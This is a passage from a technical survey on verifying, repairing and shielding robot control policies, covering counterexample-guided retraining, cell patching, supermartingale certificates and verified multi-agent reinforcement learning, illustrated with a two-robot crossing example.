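and the check passes.

The rule lengthens a mission by 20 seconds on average, because each yield takes 5 seconds and a mission has four blind encounters on average. Whether this delay is acceptable depends on the deadline T in the delivery requirement, P≥0.95 [¬collision U≤T delivered]. Suppose that a mission without yields or collisions always ends 30 seconds before the deadline. The old policy then delivers safely and on time with a probability of 96.1%. The new policy is on time only if the mission has at most six blind encounters, which lowers the probability to 91.0%. It therefore fails a check that the old policy passed, even though its average delay is well under 30 seconds. With 35 seconds to spare, there is time for a seventh yield, so the probability rises to 96.4% and the new policy passes both checks.

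Only A yields, because if both robots followed the rule, neither would ever cross at a blind encounter.

The 0.001 is also an assumption until somebody tests it. The 1% limit allows a collision risk of about 0.0025 at each blind encounter, and showing with 95% confidence that the risk is no higher than that takes about 1,200 blind encounters without a collision.

### Four ways to find a change

An engineer can think of the yielding rule because the crossing is simple. For larger models and learned policies, a program usually has to find the change. The table compares four ways to do this.

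| Method | What it needs | What else it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesise a new policy from the model | An MDP with all its probabilities, small enough to solve | Anything the formulas leave open |
| Retrain with counterexamples | Demonstrations or a simulator, and a checker that returns counterexamples | Any action in any state |
| Patch the failing region | A controller divided into cells, and bounds on where each action can lead | No action outside the patch, but the robot may reach new states |
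| Retrain together with a certificate | Equations of motion and the distribution of the noise | Any action, but the certificate covers the whole property it was built for |

All four can break behaviour that passed before, so the engineers have to repeat every check, including the ones that the old policy passed.

Synthesis suits the crossing best. The engineers add "yield" to the MDP as an action and have the model checker search for the fastest policy with a mission risk of at most 1%. That policy will yield only some of the time. For example, yielding at random in 84% of blind encounters gives a mission risk of 0.97% and adds 16.8 seconds, compared with 20 for always yielding. This saves 3.2 seconds but uses up nearly all of the safety margin. If the true risk of a yield is 0.0012 instead of 0.001, the mission risk rises to 1.04%, which exceeds the limit. It is therefore better to search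 with a stricter limit than the one in the requirement, or with intervals for the probabilities.

A synthesised policy may also differ from the old one wherever the formulas allow a choice. If the old policy happened to keep robots out of an aisle where people load trolleys, and no formula mentions that aisle, the new policy may send robots through it. If a trained network controls the robots, synthesis discards it, whereas the other three methods can start from it.

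### Retraining with counterexamples

Zhou and Li developed an early version of the retraining loop, called counterexample-guided apprenticeship learning, or CEGAL. In *apprenticeship learning*, a program is given an expert's demonstrations but not the reward the expert is trying to earn. It models this reward as a weighted sum of known features of each state, such as the distance to the goal, and tries to estimate the weights. For each policy, it adds up the features over its runs, counting later steps less. Two policies with the same totals earn the same reward whatever the weights are, so the program can imitate the expert by matching the expert's totals.

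CEGAL also learns from a model checker's counterexamples. It keeps a list of safe policies and a list of counterexamples, and repeats these steps:

1. PRISM checks the latest policy against the safety requirement.
2. If the policy passes, it goes on the list of safe policies. If its totals are also close enough to the expert's, the program returns it and stops.
3. If the policy fails, a second tool computes a counterexample. The program adds up the features along its paths too.
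4. The program chooses new weights for the reward and computes the best policy for them.

In step 4, the program compares the rewards that the stored totals would earn under each choice of weights:

k × (expert − safe policy) + (1 − k) × (safe policy − counterexample)

The two safe policies in this expression can be different. The program looks for weights that maximize the smallest value of the expression over everything on the two lists. The number k sets the balance between imitating the expert and staying away from the bad paths. It starts at 1, where only the expert matters. After each failure, k moves halfway towards a lower bound. After each success, the lower bound rises to the current k, and k goes back to 1. If k is within 0.00001 of the bound and the policy still fails, the program stops and returns the safe policy closest to the expert.

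The user has to supply the first policy on the safe list, so the list is never empty. Every policy on the list has passed the check. The program returns either a policy from the list or one that has just passed, so its output is always safe.

A safe starting policy is often easy to find. On a grid, for example, the robot can stay in its first cell. Zhou and Li prove that the final policy is never further from the expert than the starting policy, but in the worst case the loop returns the starting policy unchanged. At the crossing, both robots might then wait at the edge until their batteries run out. If Pmin is above the limit, no safe policy exists and the loop can't start.

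The proof that the loop ends is less useful in practice. With the published settings, k reaches its minimum after about 17 failures in a row. But a success may raise the bound by as little as 0.000005, so the proof allows up to 200,000 such increases. In the experiments, the program stopped within 50 rounds.

### Results under strict limits

On the grid from the previous section, learning from safe demonstrations alone had produced a policy with a risk of 82.6%. CEGAL reduced the risk to 19.0% under a limit of 20%, and to 4.2% under a limit of 5%. Both of its policies are also safer than the expert's, which has a risk of 24.6%.

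Zhou and Li also tested two standard control problems. In cart-pole, a cart moves left and right to balance a pole for up to 200 steps. The system is unsafe when the pole leans more than 20 degrees while the cart is far off-centre on the same side. In mountain-car, a car has to rock back and forth in a valley to reach the top within 66 steps, with speed limits near both peaks.

| Limit on risk | Cart-pole: risk | Steps balanced (more is better) | Mountain-car: risk | Steps to the top (fewer is better) |
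|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, demonstrations only | 49.1% | 165 | 69.2% | 54 |
| 60% | – | – | 43.4% | 57 |
| 50% | – | – | 47.2% | 55 |
| 40% | – | – | 29.3% | 61 |
| 30% | 17.2% | 121 | 18.9% | 64 |
| 25% | 9.3% | 136 | – | – |
| 20% | 17.2% | 122 | 4.9% | never arrives |
| 15% | 6.9% | 118 | – | – |
| 10% | 7.2% | 136 | – | – |
| 5% | 0.04% | 83 | – | – |
| Safest possible policy | 0.0% | 8 | 0.0% | never arrives |

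Every policy the loop produces meets its limit, but policies under the strictest limits perform much worse. The safest cart-pole policy lets the pole fall, and the safest mountain-car policy keeps the car at the bottom of the valley.

Zhou and Li say the loss occurs because a tighter limit leaves less room to manoeuvre. This must be part of the reason, but the search also seems to lose some performance. The cart-pole policy found under the 10% limit is both safer and better at balancing than the one found under the 30% limit, so the search at 30% missed a better policy that its limit allowed. Under the 5% limit, the search used all 50 rounds and the risk was 0.04%, less than a hundredth of the limit. A policy with a risk of 4% might have kept the pole up for longer.

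The step counts come from the simulator, but the risks come from an MDP that Zhou and Li built from sampled runs, so the guarantee applies only to that MDP.

### Two robots, and repairs that undo each other

Zhao (2022), in *Safety-Aware Multi-Agent Apprenticeship Learning*, extended CEGAL to two robots on a grid. Without the safety check, the robots entered an unsafe cell with probabilities of 92% and 87%. With it, the probabilities fell to 34% and 26%, still above the 25% limit. Zhao states the same guarantee as for one robot, so a correct run from a safe starting policy should not have returned these policies. If the two robots are treated as independent, the probability that at least one of them enters an unsafe cell is 51% with the check.

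They really are independent in this test, because neither robot can affect the other, and the program checks each robot's policy separately. The experiment therefore doesn't test collisions, which are the main concern for A and B. It still uses a joint model, which slows it down. One round took about 54 seconds with 4,096 joint states, and an hour and 46 minutes with 65,536. At the slower speed, the maximum of 200 rounds would take about two weeks.

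Retraining can also bring back an old failure while removing a new one. Boetius and Leue (2024), in *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics*, show how this could keep a repair loop from ever finishing. Simulating a whole run for every small change to a network is slow, so they propose training a second network, a *safety critic*, to predict how close a run from a given state will come to an unsafe state. In each round, the program first corrects the critic until it recognises the known counterexamples, then changes the policy until the critic rates their starting states as safe.

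The critic can forget. If the program corrects it only on the failures of the current policy, it may stop recognising the failures of the original one. The policy can then return to its original weights, and the loop starts again from the beginning. Boetius and Leue prevent this by keeping the old unsafe runs in the critic's training data. This is a sensible precaution for any kind of retraining: engineers should keep every counterexample they have ever found and test each new policy on all of them. (They can also retrain on the moments when a safety monitor had to step in, which comes up with checks at runtime.)

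If the loop ends and its verifier finds every failure, the resulting policy is safe, but nothing guarantees that the loop will end. The proposal includes no experiments. It also assumes that each action has exactly one outcome, so it can't directly handle a probability limit such as 1%.

### Patching only the cells that fail

A patch replaces the policy's action only in the states where it causes trouble. These states can be hard to find because the action to replace is often not the last one before the crash. If A is two metres from the crossing and needs three metres to stop, braking is too late. The patch has to apply to an earlier state, where A still has room to stop.

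*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) describes ReachECO, a program that searches backwards for this point. It works on controllers that divide the state space, for example all combinations of position and speed, into a finite number of cells and take one action throughout each cell. The paper's controllers learn much as neural networks do, but each one is equivalent to a digital circuit of small lookup tables. A patch adds a correction to the circuit's output in the chosen cells and leaves it unchanged everywhere else.

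Forward *reachability analysis* starts with boxes that cover every permitted starting state. For each box, the program looks up the controller's action and computes new boxes that are certain to contain every state the system could be in at the next step. It also bounds all the states in between, since a robot can hit an obstacle between two decisions. It then splits the new boxes along the cell borders and repeats the process. The boxes may be larger than necessary, but they contain every reachable state, so if none of them touches an unsafe state, the system can't reach one. If the new boxes at some step all lie inside the old ones, the result holds forever.

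**Backward.** If a box leads to an unsafe state, the program tries other actions there. If none of them helps, it goes back one step and looks for an action that leaves two safe steps, then goes back another step and looks for three, and so on. Along the way, it can find regions where no available action avoids a later violation. It then treats these regions as unsafe so that it doesn't search them again.

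Two failures may need different actions in the same cell, but each cell can have only one action. Suppose one patch requires robot A to brake in a cell because B is ahead, and another requires A to keep moving there because a third robot is close behind. ReachECO therefore keeps all the safe alternatives it has found for each failure, and a constraint solver looks for one action per cell that works for every failure. It prefers solutions close to the original controller. If there is no solution, the program goes further back in time for the conflicting patches.

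After a repair, the forward analysis restarts from the earliest step that the repair could affect. This is necessary even though the patch does not change any other cells, because a robot that brakes earlier arrives in cells it might never have entered before.

Kresse and colleagues prove three things about the method:

- **Soundness.** If ReachECO returns a controller, no run of the modelled system from the permitted starting states reaches an unsafe state within the stated number of steps. If the boxes stopped spreading, this holds for all time.
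- **Termination.** With finitely many cells, actions and steps, the program always ends, provided that the constraint solver finds a solution whenever there is one. It returns either a certified controller or "unknown".
- **Completeness.** If some choice of actions for the same cells would pass the check, ReachECO finds one that does, as long as it tries every action and the constraint solver doesn't run out of time.

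In practice, trying every action takes too long. The experiments used a shorter list of candidates, such as full braking, so an "unknown" might only mean that the right action wasn't on the list. It might also mean that the boxes were too large.

### Thirty-nine cells

One of the test controllers steers a car around two obstacles. It never failed in 1,000 simulated runs, but ReachECO could not certify it, because the boxes touched an unsafe region after three steps. The program ran 1,358 searches that looked one step ahead, 88 that looked two and seven that looked three. After 42 seconds, it had changed the action in 39 cells and the controller passed.

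The sampled runs almost never visited some of these cells. Kresse and colleagues say that the original controller may have had rare failures there, or the boxes may have been too conservative, and they can't tell which. The difference might not matter for a requirement such as the one at the crossing. A thousand runs without a failure give a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval from 0 to 0.37%, so the original controller would already have met a limit of 1% in simulation. ReachECO checks whether a failure is possible at all, which is a stricter test.

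In a docking task, one controller was safe in only 75.9% of simulated runs from the starting region. ReachECO changed 3,309 of its cells, fewer than one in 100,000, and certified it in about an hour. A second controller passed without changes.

In a cruise-control task, all five controllers passed after repair, and the result holds for an unlimited time. Their average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. Repair time depended mostly on what information the program had about lost regions. On a smaller set of starting states, repair took 163 seconds when the program did not use lost regions, 29 seconds when it identified them during the repair, and 3 seconds when it had them from the start.

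On the cruise-control task, ReachECO changed 8.2% of the cells when given the lost regions, while retraining the same kind of controller on failures found by a verifier changed 96.9%. Both methods led to certified controllers. Another retraining method, which knew only the unsafe states, produced no certified controllers. None of its controllers was safe in every simulated run, and some lost a lot of reward. These results support the view that patching disturbs a controller less than retraining does, at least for controllers made of cells.

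ReachECO has two serious limits for robot teams. It repairs single systems with few dimensions, but each added robot increases the dimensions of a team's joint state. It also proves that a model has no violations and doesn't compute a probability. A reachability analysis of the crossing would have to treat a lost message as possible, however rare. The yielding policy would therefore fail because it still collides in one blind encounter in a thousand, even though it comfortably meets the 1% limit.

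### Training the policy together with a proof

The remaining method does give a probability. It looks for a *supermartingale*, a function that assigns each state a number and whose value never rises on average from one step to the next. The standard intuition comes from a gambler who starts with £1 and plays only fair or unfavourable games. The gambler has at most a 1% chance of ever holding £100, since otherwise gamblers like this would end up with more than £1 on average.

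Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, turned this into a certificate for robot policies. To prove that a system reaches its target without entering an unsafe state with probability at least p, they look for a function V with these properties:

- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 in every starting state.
- V is at least 1 / (1 − p) in every unsafe state.
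- Until the system reaches the target, V falls on average by at least some fixed amount at each step. (This need not hold where V is already above 1 / (1 − p).)

For p = 99%, the certificate's value has to rise from 1 to 100 in an unsafe run, even though it falls on average, so the probability of such a run is at most 1%. Because the average falls steadily, the system can't wait forever, so the policy in which both robots stand at the edge gets no certificate.

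The crossing is small enough to write such a function by hand. With n encounters left, let

V(n) = 0.05 × n and V(collision) = 100.

A mission starts with 20 encounters to go, so V is 1. With the yielding policy, its average value after the first encounter is

0.0002 × 100 + 0.9998 × 0.95 = 0.970,

which is lower than 1. The same calculation gives a fall of at least 0.03 for every other n, so the team completes the mission without a collision with probability at least 99%. The true figure is 99.6%, but the certificate only has to prove the 99%. With the old policy, the average after the first encounter would be

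0.002 × 100 + 0.998 × 0.95 = 1.148,

so V rises and the proof fails. No other function could rescue it, since the old policy's true risk is 3.9%.

A robot with continuous positions and speeds has too many states to check one by one, and a suitable function V is hard to guess, so a neural network represents V. Two programs then take turns: a *learner* trains the network on sampled states, and a *verifier* checks the conditions over the whole state space. Where the conditions fail, the verifier adds those states to the training data. *Learning Provably Stabilizing Neural Controllers for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2022) uses the same kind of loop to prove stability. Its learner changes the policy along with the certificate, and the program returns no policy if time runs out. The loop from Žikelić and colleagues can train a policy from scratch, check a fixed one, or adjust one that has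 failed. *VeRecycle* (2025), which is about reusing certificates after a system changes, calls this kind of loop the state of the art.

### How high the proved probability can go

The verifier divides the state space into cells and has to show that the conditions hold throughout each one. It calculates the average fall in V at the cell's centre and allows for how much V can change between there and the edge. The steeper V is, the smaller the cells have to be, so verifying high probabilities takes more computation. For a probability of 99.9999%, V has to rise from 1 in the starting states to a million in the unsafe ones.

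In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024), Badings, Koops and colleagues train a network to represent the logarithm of V instead, which only has to rise from 0 to 13.8. They also calculate a tighter bound on how steep the network can be.

Like the earlier refinement methods, their verifier distinguishes a fault in the model from a fault in the policy. If the conditions fail at the centre of a cell, the certificate is wrong, and the learner has to change either the certificate or the policy. If they hold at the centre but the verifier can't prove them for the rest of the cell, the cell may be too large, so the verifier splits it.

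On four tasks with two-dimensional states, including one about avoiding collisions, this version proved a probability of 99.9999% in under three minutes on average. On the collision task, the researchers' own version of the older method took about four minutes to prove 80% and failed to prove 90%. Each additional dimension makes the problem much harder. For a robot with three state variables, the new version proved 99.99% in under seven minutes but not 99.9999%. With four variables, it proved 99.99% within 90 minutes in only five of ten attempts.

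*Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) builds verification into training, so it needs no separate verifier. During training, the program adds up the worst possible violation of each condition in each cell and tries to reduce this sum. Once the sum reaches zero, the certificate is valid everywhere. The sum also depends on the policy's weights, so every training step pushes the policy towards behaviour that the program can certify. The program can also first prove a low probability, then raise the target step by step until it reaches the required one.

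The method trained policies for four systems and proved that each succeeds with at least 95% probability. A pendulum took five minutes. The hardest case, a tilt-rotor aircraft with three state variables changing from near-hover to forward flight, took almost 23 hours and 167,411 cells. All four policies succeeded every time in simulation, so the 95% lower bound is probably loose. But a limit like the one at the crossing requires 99%, and the paper doesn't report whether the method could prove that for the aircraft.

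Checking a certificate for a fixed system, without training a policy, worked with up to five variables, and the largest case took 32 hours. For ten variables, Kong and colleagues switch to random sampling, which took 94 seconds and gave a success probability of 99.9994%. With very high confidence, the conditions hold in all but at most 0.013% of the state space. The 99.9994% is correct if they also hold in the remainder, but otherwise the success probability is unproven. That remainder could be a small region around the crossing where two robots collide.

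If A and B keep to fixed lanes, each robot has a position and a speed, so the pair has four variables, which is about the limit for these methods. If the robots can move freely across the floor, each has two coordinates and two components of velocity, so the pair has eight variables, and a third robot brings the total to twelve. The certificates also prove only that the robots will arrive eventually, so the engineers have to check separately whether the loads arrive by step T.

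## From a verified model to a final trained policy

Two robots in fixed lanes have four variables, which is already about the limit for the certificate methods. A robot in a realistic simulator has many more, such as laser readings, wheel speeds and the positions of its teammates. Engineers can get around this by first verifying a small, coarse model of the mission to find out which choices are safe in it. The robots then learn in the detailed simulator, where a program restricts them to those choices. At the crossing, engineers would use the coarse model to determine that A yields at blind encounters, and the robots would learn the speeds, the braking and the order of the deliveries.

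### Two robots in a nuclear plant

Riley, Calinescu and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Quantitative Verification for Assured Multi-Agent Policies*, call this design assured multi-agent reinforcement learning. In their test case, two simulated robots patrol a nuclear plant with six rooms, one of which, room 4, is highly radioactive. The team has three requirements:

| Requirement | Formula |
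|---|---|
| Visit every room three times, with probability at least 0.8 | P≥0.80 [F finished] |
| Keep at least 35% of the battery | R≥0.35 [F finished] |
| Keep the total risk of radiation damage within 0.20 | R≤0.20 [F finished] |

The first stage is an abstract MDP. It records which room each robot is in and whether each room has had zero, one, two, or at least three visits. That makes 6^2 × 4^6 = 147,456 combinations, few enough for PRISM to handle. An action is a route from one room to another, and a robot in room 3 has six to choose from. The model leaves out travel times and all movement within a room. Its battery calculations assume the longest distance between two rooms.

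The battery formula makes sense only if R is the charge left at the end. But in the part of the PRISM model that Riley and colleagues print, the "energy" reward counts the charge used, which would need an upper limit instead.

The risk in room 4 depends on how long a robot stays there, and so on the doors it uses:

| Route through room 4 | Seconds inside | Risk per visit |
|---|---|---|
| In and out by hallway A | 30 | 0.03 |
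| In by one hallway and out by the other | 34 | 0.04 |
| In and out by hallway D | 46 | 0.07 |

Of all the combinations of three visits, only three from hallway D and back exceed the limit of 0.20, with a total of 0.21. Three visits from hallway A and back total 0.09. The limit therefore excludes very little unless the robots visit more often than they need to.

Adding the risks is slightly too cautious. If each visit from hallway D damages a robot with probability 0.07, independently of the others, the risks of three visits add up to 21%, but the probability of any damage is 1 − 0.93^3 = 19.6%, which is within the limit. Riley and colleagues also want to limit the time a single robot spends in room 4, but a joint total is the same whether one robot makes all three visits or the two share them. A limit for each robot would need its own formula.

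In the second stage, PRISM searches for a policy that meets the requirements while keeping battery use and risk low. If it finds several, the user can choose, for example, between one that saves more battery and one that carries less risk. The result is a list of moves, such as "robot 1 goes from room 3 to room 1".

The third stage turns this list into restrictions on what each robot may do in a 3D simulator. Each robot got two rooms to itself, and the robots shared the other two. Both learned by *Q-learning*, in which a robot keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action will bring in each state. They received more reward for visiting rooms that had gone unattended for longer and for moves that used little battery. During training, they explored with probability 0.5 and otherwise took the action with the highest estimate.

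### Results in the simulator

Riley and colleagues ran 200 training episodes with the restrictions and 200 without. The unrestricted robots needed more than 150 episodes before they consistently finished the patrol without draining a battery. Their final policy had a joint risk of 0.09, the lowest possible for three visits, but it failed the battery requirement. The restricted robots learned to finish sooner and kept enough charge from very early on. They took more risk than the minimum but never exceeded the limit.

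*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar contrast for a single agent on a slippery grid with lava. Without restrictions, the agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept violating the safety rule throughout training. With a *shield*, a program that blocks or replaces unsafe actions, it violated the rule only a few times.

The plant experiment is a better test of the restrictions than of the final policy. The robots often explored actions other than those they had learned to prefer, and the permitted moves still kept the risk within its limit. But the policy was changing during the 200 episodes, so they provide little evidence of how often the last policy would fail. The plant is also a small example, as Riley and colleagues acknowledge.

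If PRISM finds no policy, they advise returning to the first stage and possibly changing the safety constraints. This is risky if it means raising the limit until something passes. Suppose radiation rose until even the shortest visit carried a risk of 0.07. Three visits would then always exceed the limit of 0.20, and raising it to 0.21 would satisfy the formula without protecting the robots. Better shielding or two visits instead of three would lower the risk itself. If the battery requirement fails instead, the cause may be the worst-case distances in the model, which can legitimately be replaced with measured upper bounds.

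### Refining the model before training

Liu and Li (2024), in *Runtime Verification-Based Safe MARL for Optimized Safety Policy Generation for Multi-Robot Systems*, apply the same two-level design to warehouse robots, but refine the model when a check fails. Their model is a *safety-constrained Markov game*, a stochastic game with safety constraints in which the robots are the players. They use "runtime verification" to mean repeated model checking of this game, not monitoring. This checking is meant to make the robots' behaviour safe before training starts.

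The cycle has four steps:

1. PRISM-games, the version of PRISM for stochastic games, checks the game against safety and task properties in rPATL.
2. If a property fails, the check yields a counterexample, a sequence of states and actions that violates it.
3. The counterexample guides a refinement, which either splits states or actions into finer ones or removes those that are unsafe or unexpected.
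4. The cycle repeats until every property holds or no further refinement is possible.

*PRISM-games 3.0* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2020) describes the version of the tool that Liu and Li cite. This version can handle players who move at the same time, as robots do.

A single sequence can refute a ban on collisions, but not a limit such as 1%.

Step 3 combines two repairs that this procedure otherwise keeps separate. Splitting a state makes the model more exact. Removing an action changes the policy, so the real controller must also block that action. Removing a state is even riskier, because the robots can reach it by chance whatever actions they choose. In the three-state chain for the crossing, an engineer could delete *collision* and divide its probability of 0.001 between the other two states. The computed risk would then drop to 0, even though A and B would still crash as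 often as before.

The sound way to exclude a state is to remove every action that can lead to it. At the crossing, this would leave no way to enter, because even with the yielding rule, one blind encounter in a thousand ends in a collision. Both robots would wait at the edge forever. Removing actions therefore suits requirements that forbid an event altogether, but with a limit of 1%, the engineers have to decide how much risk to leave in.

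Training can begin if the cycle stops because every property holds. If it stops because nobody can refine the model any further, the check has failed, and the game shouldn't guide training until someone changes the robots, the layout or the task.

### What the safety query tests

Liu and Li report three results from PRISM-games:

| Query | Result |
|---|---|
| ⟨⟨player1, player2⟩⟩ Pmax=? [F "reach_target"] | 1.0 |
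| ⟨⟨player1, player2⟩⟩ Rmin=? [C] | 0.0 |
| ⟨⟨player1, player2⟩⟩ Pmin=? [F "safe"] | 1.0 |

The double brackets list the players who act together, here both robots. The first result means that some joint policy reaches the target with probability 1. The second gives the lowest total reward or penalty the robots can achieve. If R penalizes unsafe events, a value of 0 shows that the robots can avoid all penalties, but two parked robots might also avoid them.

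The third result, for safety, means as written that the two robots will reach a state labelled "safe" at some time, whatever they do. If the label means only that no collision is happening at that moment, and it applies to the starting state, the query has the value 1 before either robot moves, even for a team that crashes on every mission. The first formulas for the crossing had the same confusion of F with G.

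With the same label, the query for "never unsafe" is

⟨⟨player1, player2⟩⟩ Pmin=? [G "safe"].

A result of 1.0 would mean that no joint behaviour in the model can ever produce a collision.

"Safe" could also mark an end state that the robots can reach only if they have not collided on the way. In that case F is the right operator, and a 1.0 is an extremely strong result. It means that the robots would have no chance of crashing even if both tried to, and that neither could stand still forever. This is possible only if the model no longer contains these choices. Whether the 1.0 is meaningful therefore depends on how the label is defined.

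Anyone who publishes such a result should therefore print the label definitions next to the queries. PRISM's *robot coordination* case study does this for two robots that swap corners on a grid. It defines "crash" as both robots being in the same square. Pmax=? [F "crash"] = 0 would then show that the robots never share a square, but it would not rule out their swapping neighbouring squares in one move, which would be a head-on collision in a real aisle.

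As with the deliveries at the crossing, safety and the task also belong in one query:

⟨⟨player1, player2⟩⟩ Pmax=? [¬"crash" U "reach_target"]

A value of 1 here shows that a single joint policy can do both.

### Training with a limit on cost

In the third stage, the verified game guides a learning method that Liu and Li call safety-constrained policy optimisation, or SCPO. Each robot sees only part of the warehouse, so the robots share their observations. They also store their experiences. From a sample of these, the program estimates how much better each action turned out than the average. It then changes each robot's policy to increase the reward while keeping the expected cost within a limit. A *trust region* keeps each change small, and if a change would still break the limit, the program scales it back. If the updated policy still exceeds the limit, the program uses the next update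 only to reduce the cost.

As that last rule shows, SCPO limits an average estimated from samples and corrects violations afterwards, whereas Riley and colleagues restrict actions, removing forbidden moves before a robot can try them.

Liu and Li tested SCPO in RWARE, a widely used warehouse simulator, against three methods without a safety constraint. Their results table contains these counts:

| Training steps | SCPO | SEAC | SNAC | IAC |
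|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 3 | 15 | 18 | 23 |
| 30 million | 1 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| 50 million | 0 | 10 | 15 | 18 |
| 80 million | 0 | 7 | 12 | 15 |

The counts presumably refer to unsafe events such as collisions, because Liu and Li conclude from the experiments that their policy is safer than those of existing methods. If so, SCPO does much better than SEAC, the best of the others. But its count started at 3, after the game had passed its check. If the verification had carried over to training, there should have been no unsafe events.

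A final count of 0 is also hard to interpret without the number of missions. A hundred missions without an event would not be enough to show that the event's probability is within a 1% limit, but 10,000 would. The table has no column for SCPO without the verified game, so the improvement could come entirely from the limit on cost.

### What has to hold for the guarantee to carry over

Both studies verified the model that guided training and then measured the trained robots in simulation, but they did not verify the trained policy itself. A guarantee for a model can also hold for the policy without a second check, but only under strict conditions.

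The model checker has to cover everything the learner may do, not just the best policy. Suppose the coarse model of the crossing allows A either to yield or to drive on at blind encounters. The model checker finds that always yielding gives a mission risk of 0.4%. But a learner rewarded for speed will drive on, because that saves 5 seconds each time, and the mission risk goes back up to 3.9%. The engineers therefore have to remove "drive on" from the permitted actions and compute Pmax over the rest. If A can only yield at blind encounters, Pmax is 0.4%, and every policy that keeps to the permitted actions meets the limit in this model. Even one exception per mission would raise the risk to 1.3%, which is above the limit.

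*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this condition to define soundness. A shield is sound for a property if every policy that complies with the shield satisfies the property. In the nuclear plant, PRISM's guarantee applies to the policy it synthesised, but the robots still have some choice in the shared rooms. Forbidding the 0.07 route would not extend the guarantee to these choices, because seven visits at 0.03 also add up to 0.21. The restrictions have to limit the number of visits as well as the route.

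The risk in the model also has to be at least as high as the risk in the simulator. The worst-case distances for the battery meet this condition. The times in room 4 are averages, however, so the model underestimates the risk to a robot that has to wait there while its teammate clears the door.

El Mqirmi, Belardinelli and León (2021), in *An Abstraction-based Method to Check Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement-Learning Behaviors (Extended Version)*, work out when the two levels match exactly. They point out that the earlier single-robot method, on which Riley and colleagues also build, came without any proof that a property of the abstract model holds in the detailed one. Their condition is a *stutter bisimulation*, a way of matching the states of the two models so that

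- matched states have the same labels
- whatever the robots can do in one model, they can match in the other, perhaps with several small steps in place of one large one, and with the same probability of ending up in each group of matched states
- the labels change only once along the way, from those of the starting state to those of the final state.

If such a matching exists, both models satisfy the same PCTL formulas, except those that count steps. One step in the coarse model may take 50 in the simulator, so the theorem doesn't cover formulas such as P≤0.01 [F≤T collision]. For the crossing, the engineers can remove the step limit from the formula by adding the number of remaining encounters to the state and ending the mission when it reaches zero. The delivery deadline would need a clock in the state.

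### Switching the shield off

El Mqirmi and colleagues tested their method on three robots that collect flags in a building with cameras. The detailed model has about 820 million states. Each camera is a third as likely to detect a robot on a hidden path as on a direct one, and the safety check assumes that robots always take the direct path. A program generated 1,000 abstract policies, and only one met all the requirements when checked in Storm. The robots, controlled by neural networks, then trained with a shield. Whenever a robot chose an action outside the abstract policy, the shield kept it in place and the robot received a penalty.

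For the final test, El Mqirmi and colleagues switched the shield off, on the assumption that the robots had learned not to need it.

| Probability of being caught | Limit | Storm, abstract policy | Trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 | below 15% | 0% | 0% |
| Robot 2 | below 30% | 29.7% | 11.8% |
| Robot 3 | below 30% | 17.6% | 5.2% |

The networks stayed well within the limits, largely because they could use the hidden paths. But robot 3 reached the goal in only 87.4% of the runs, compared with the 94.2% that Storm had computed for hidden paths. In 7.4% of the runs, it was neither caught nor at the goal. El Mqirmi and colleagues suspect that teammates were caught too rarely in training for the others to learn what the abstract policy required in that case. This departure from the verified policy only reduced performance somewhat, but with the shield off, nothing guarantees that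 other departures will be safe.

Engineers who want to switch off a shield can measure how often the trained policy would have needed it:

risk without the shield ≤ highest risk under the rules + probability of breaking a rule during a mission

If A and B complete 3,000 simulated missions without it and never break a rule, the second term is at most 0.12% with 95% confidence. Adding the 0.4% from the model gives 0.52%, which is within the limit. This bound is much more useful than the one for the drones' decision trees because it counts only departures from a short list of rules, not every difference between two policies. The 0.52% total still depends on the coarse model's 0.4% being correct.

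Riley's 2023 thesis takes the simpler approach of constraining the robots' actions both during and after learning. *Assured Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Safe Robotic Systems* (Riley, Calinescu and colleagues, 2022) had already extended the method to neural networks, still using PRISM to synthesise the policy.

All of this requires somebody to write the coarse model. *RECREG* (2026) is meant for cases where engineers know less in advance. It learns a backup policy that maximises the probability of staying safe and uses this policy to replace risky actions. In its model-free mode, its safety estimates converge with enough training. This guarantee is weaker than a check in advance, because accidents can happen before the estimates are accurate.

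### Robots that rely on each other's promises

A shield for a team is easiest to build if one program sees all the robots and approves their joint action. Making each robot decide by itself can rule out many safe joint actions. For example, at a blind encounter, robots A and B can each wait or drive in, and it is unsafe only if both drive in. If each robot may only do what is safe whatever the other does, both have to wait and neither ever crosses.

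*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) solves this with contracts. Each robot must always follow its own rule and may assume that the others follow theirs. For example, if A's rule is the earlier yielding rule, "A always waits at a blind encounter", B's shield can rely on A waiting, so B can safely drive in.

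The promises can depend on one another in a circle, so a program has to certify them all at once. It combines the model with a monitor for each rule, starts with every combined state, and removes those where a rule is already broken. It then removes any state where it can't give each robot a list of actions such that every combination of choices from the lists leads to a remaining state, and repeats this until nothing changes. If the starting state remains, the contract is valid, and the lists become the robots' shields. As long as every robot chooses from its list, the team stays in the certified states.

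Each robot must also be able to work out its own list from what it observes. For example, robot A can keep its promise only if it can tell that an encounter is blind.

The learner can then search the contracts that passed the check for the one that brings the most reward. During training, it switches contracts only between episodes. In the largest test cases, the program examined up to 12,001 candidate contracts and certified up to 390.

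One of the tests uses RWARE, the same simulator as Liu and Li's. An empty robot must not keep blocking a robot that is carrying a requested shelf, and the formula uses G for each robot. The simulator resolves collisions itself, so the test covers only blocking. Separate shields without contracts were impossible for this rule, because in some situations the blocking robot had no action that was safe whatever the other robot did. With contracts, Adalat and colleagues could give each robot its own shield. Where separate shields also worked without contracts, in some of the six test environments, robots with contracts earned more reward than those without and came close to the reward under a centrally controlled shield.

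The certificate holds for the trained policy without a separate check if the shields stay on, and if the coarse model has the right labels and includes every outcome possible in the simulator. The exact probabilities don't matter, because the rule must hold in every possible run. For the same reason, the method, like ReachECO, can't yet handle a probability limit such as the one at the crossing. Adalat and colleagues leave probabilistic guarantees to future work.

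## Checking again while the robots are running

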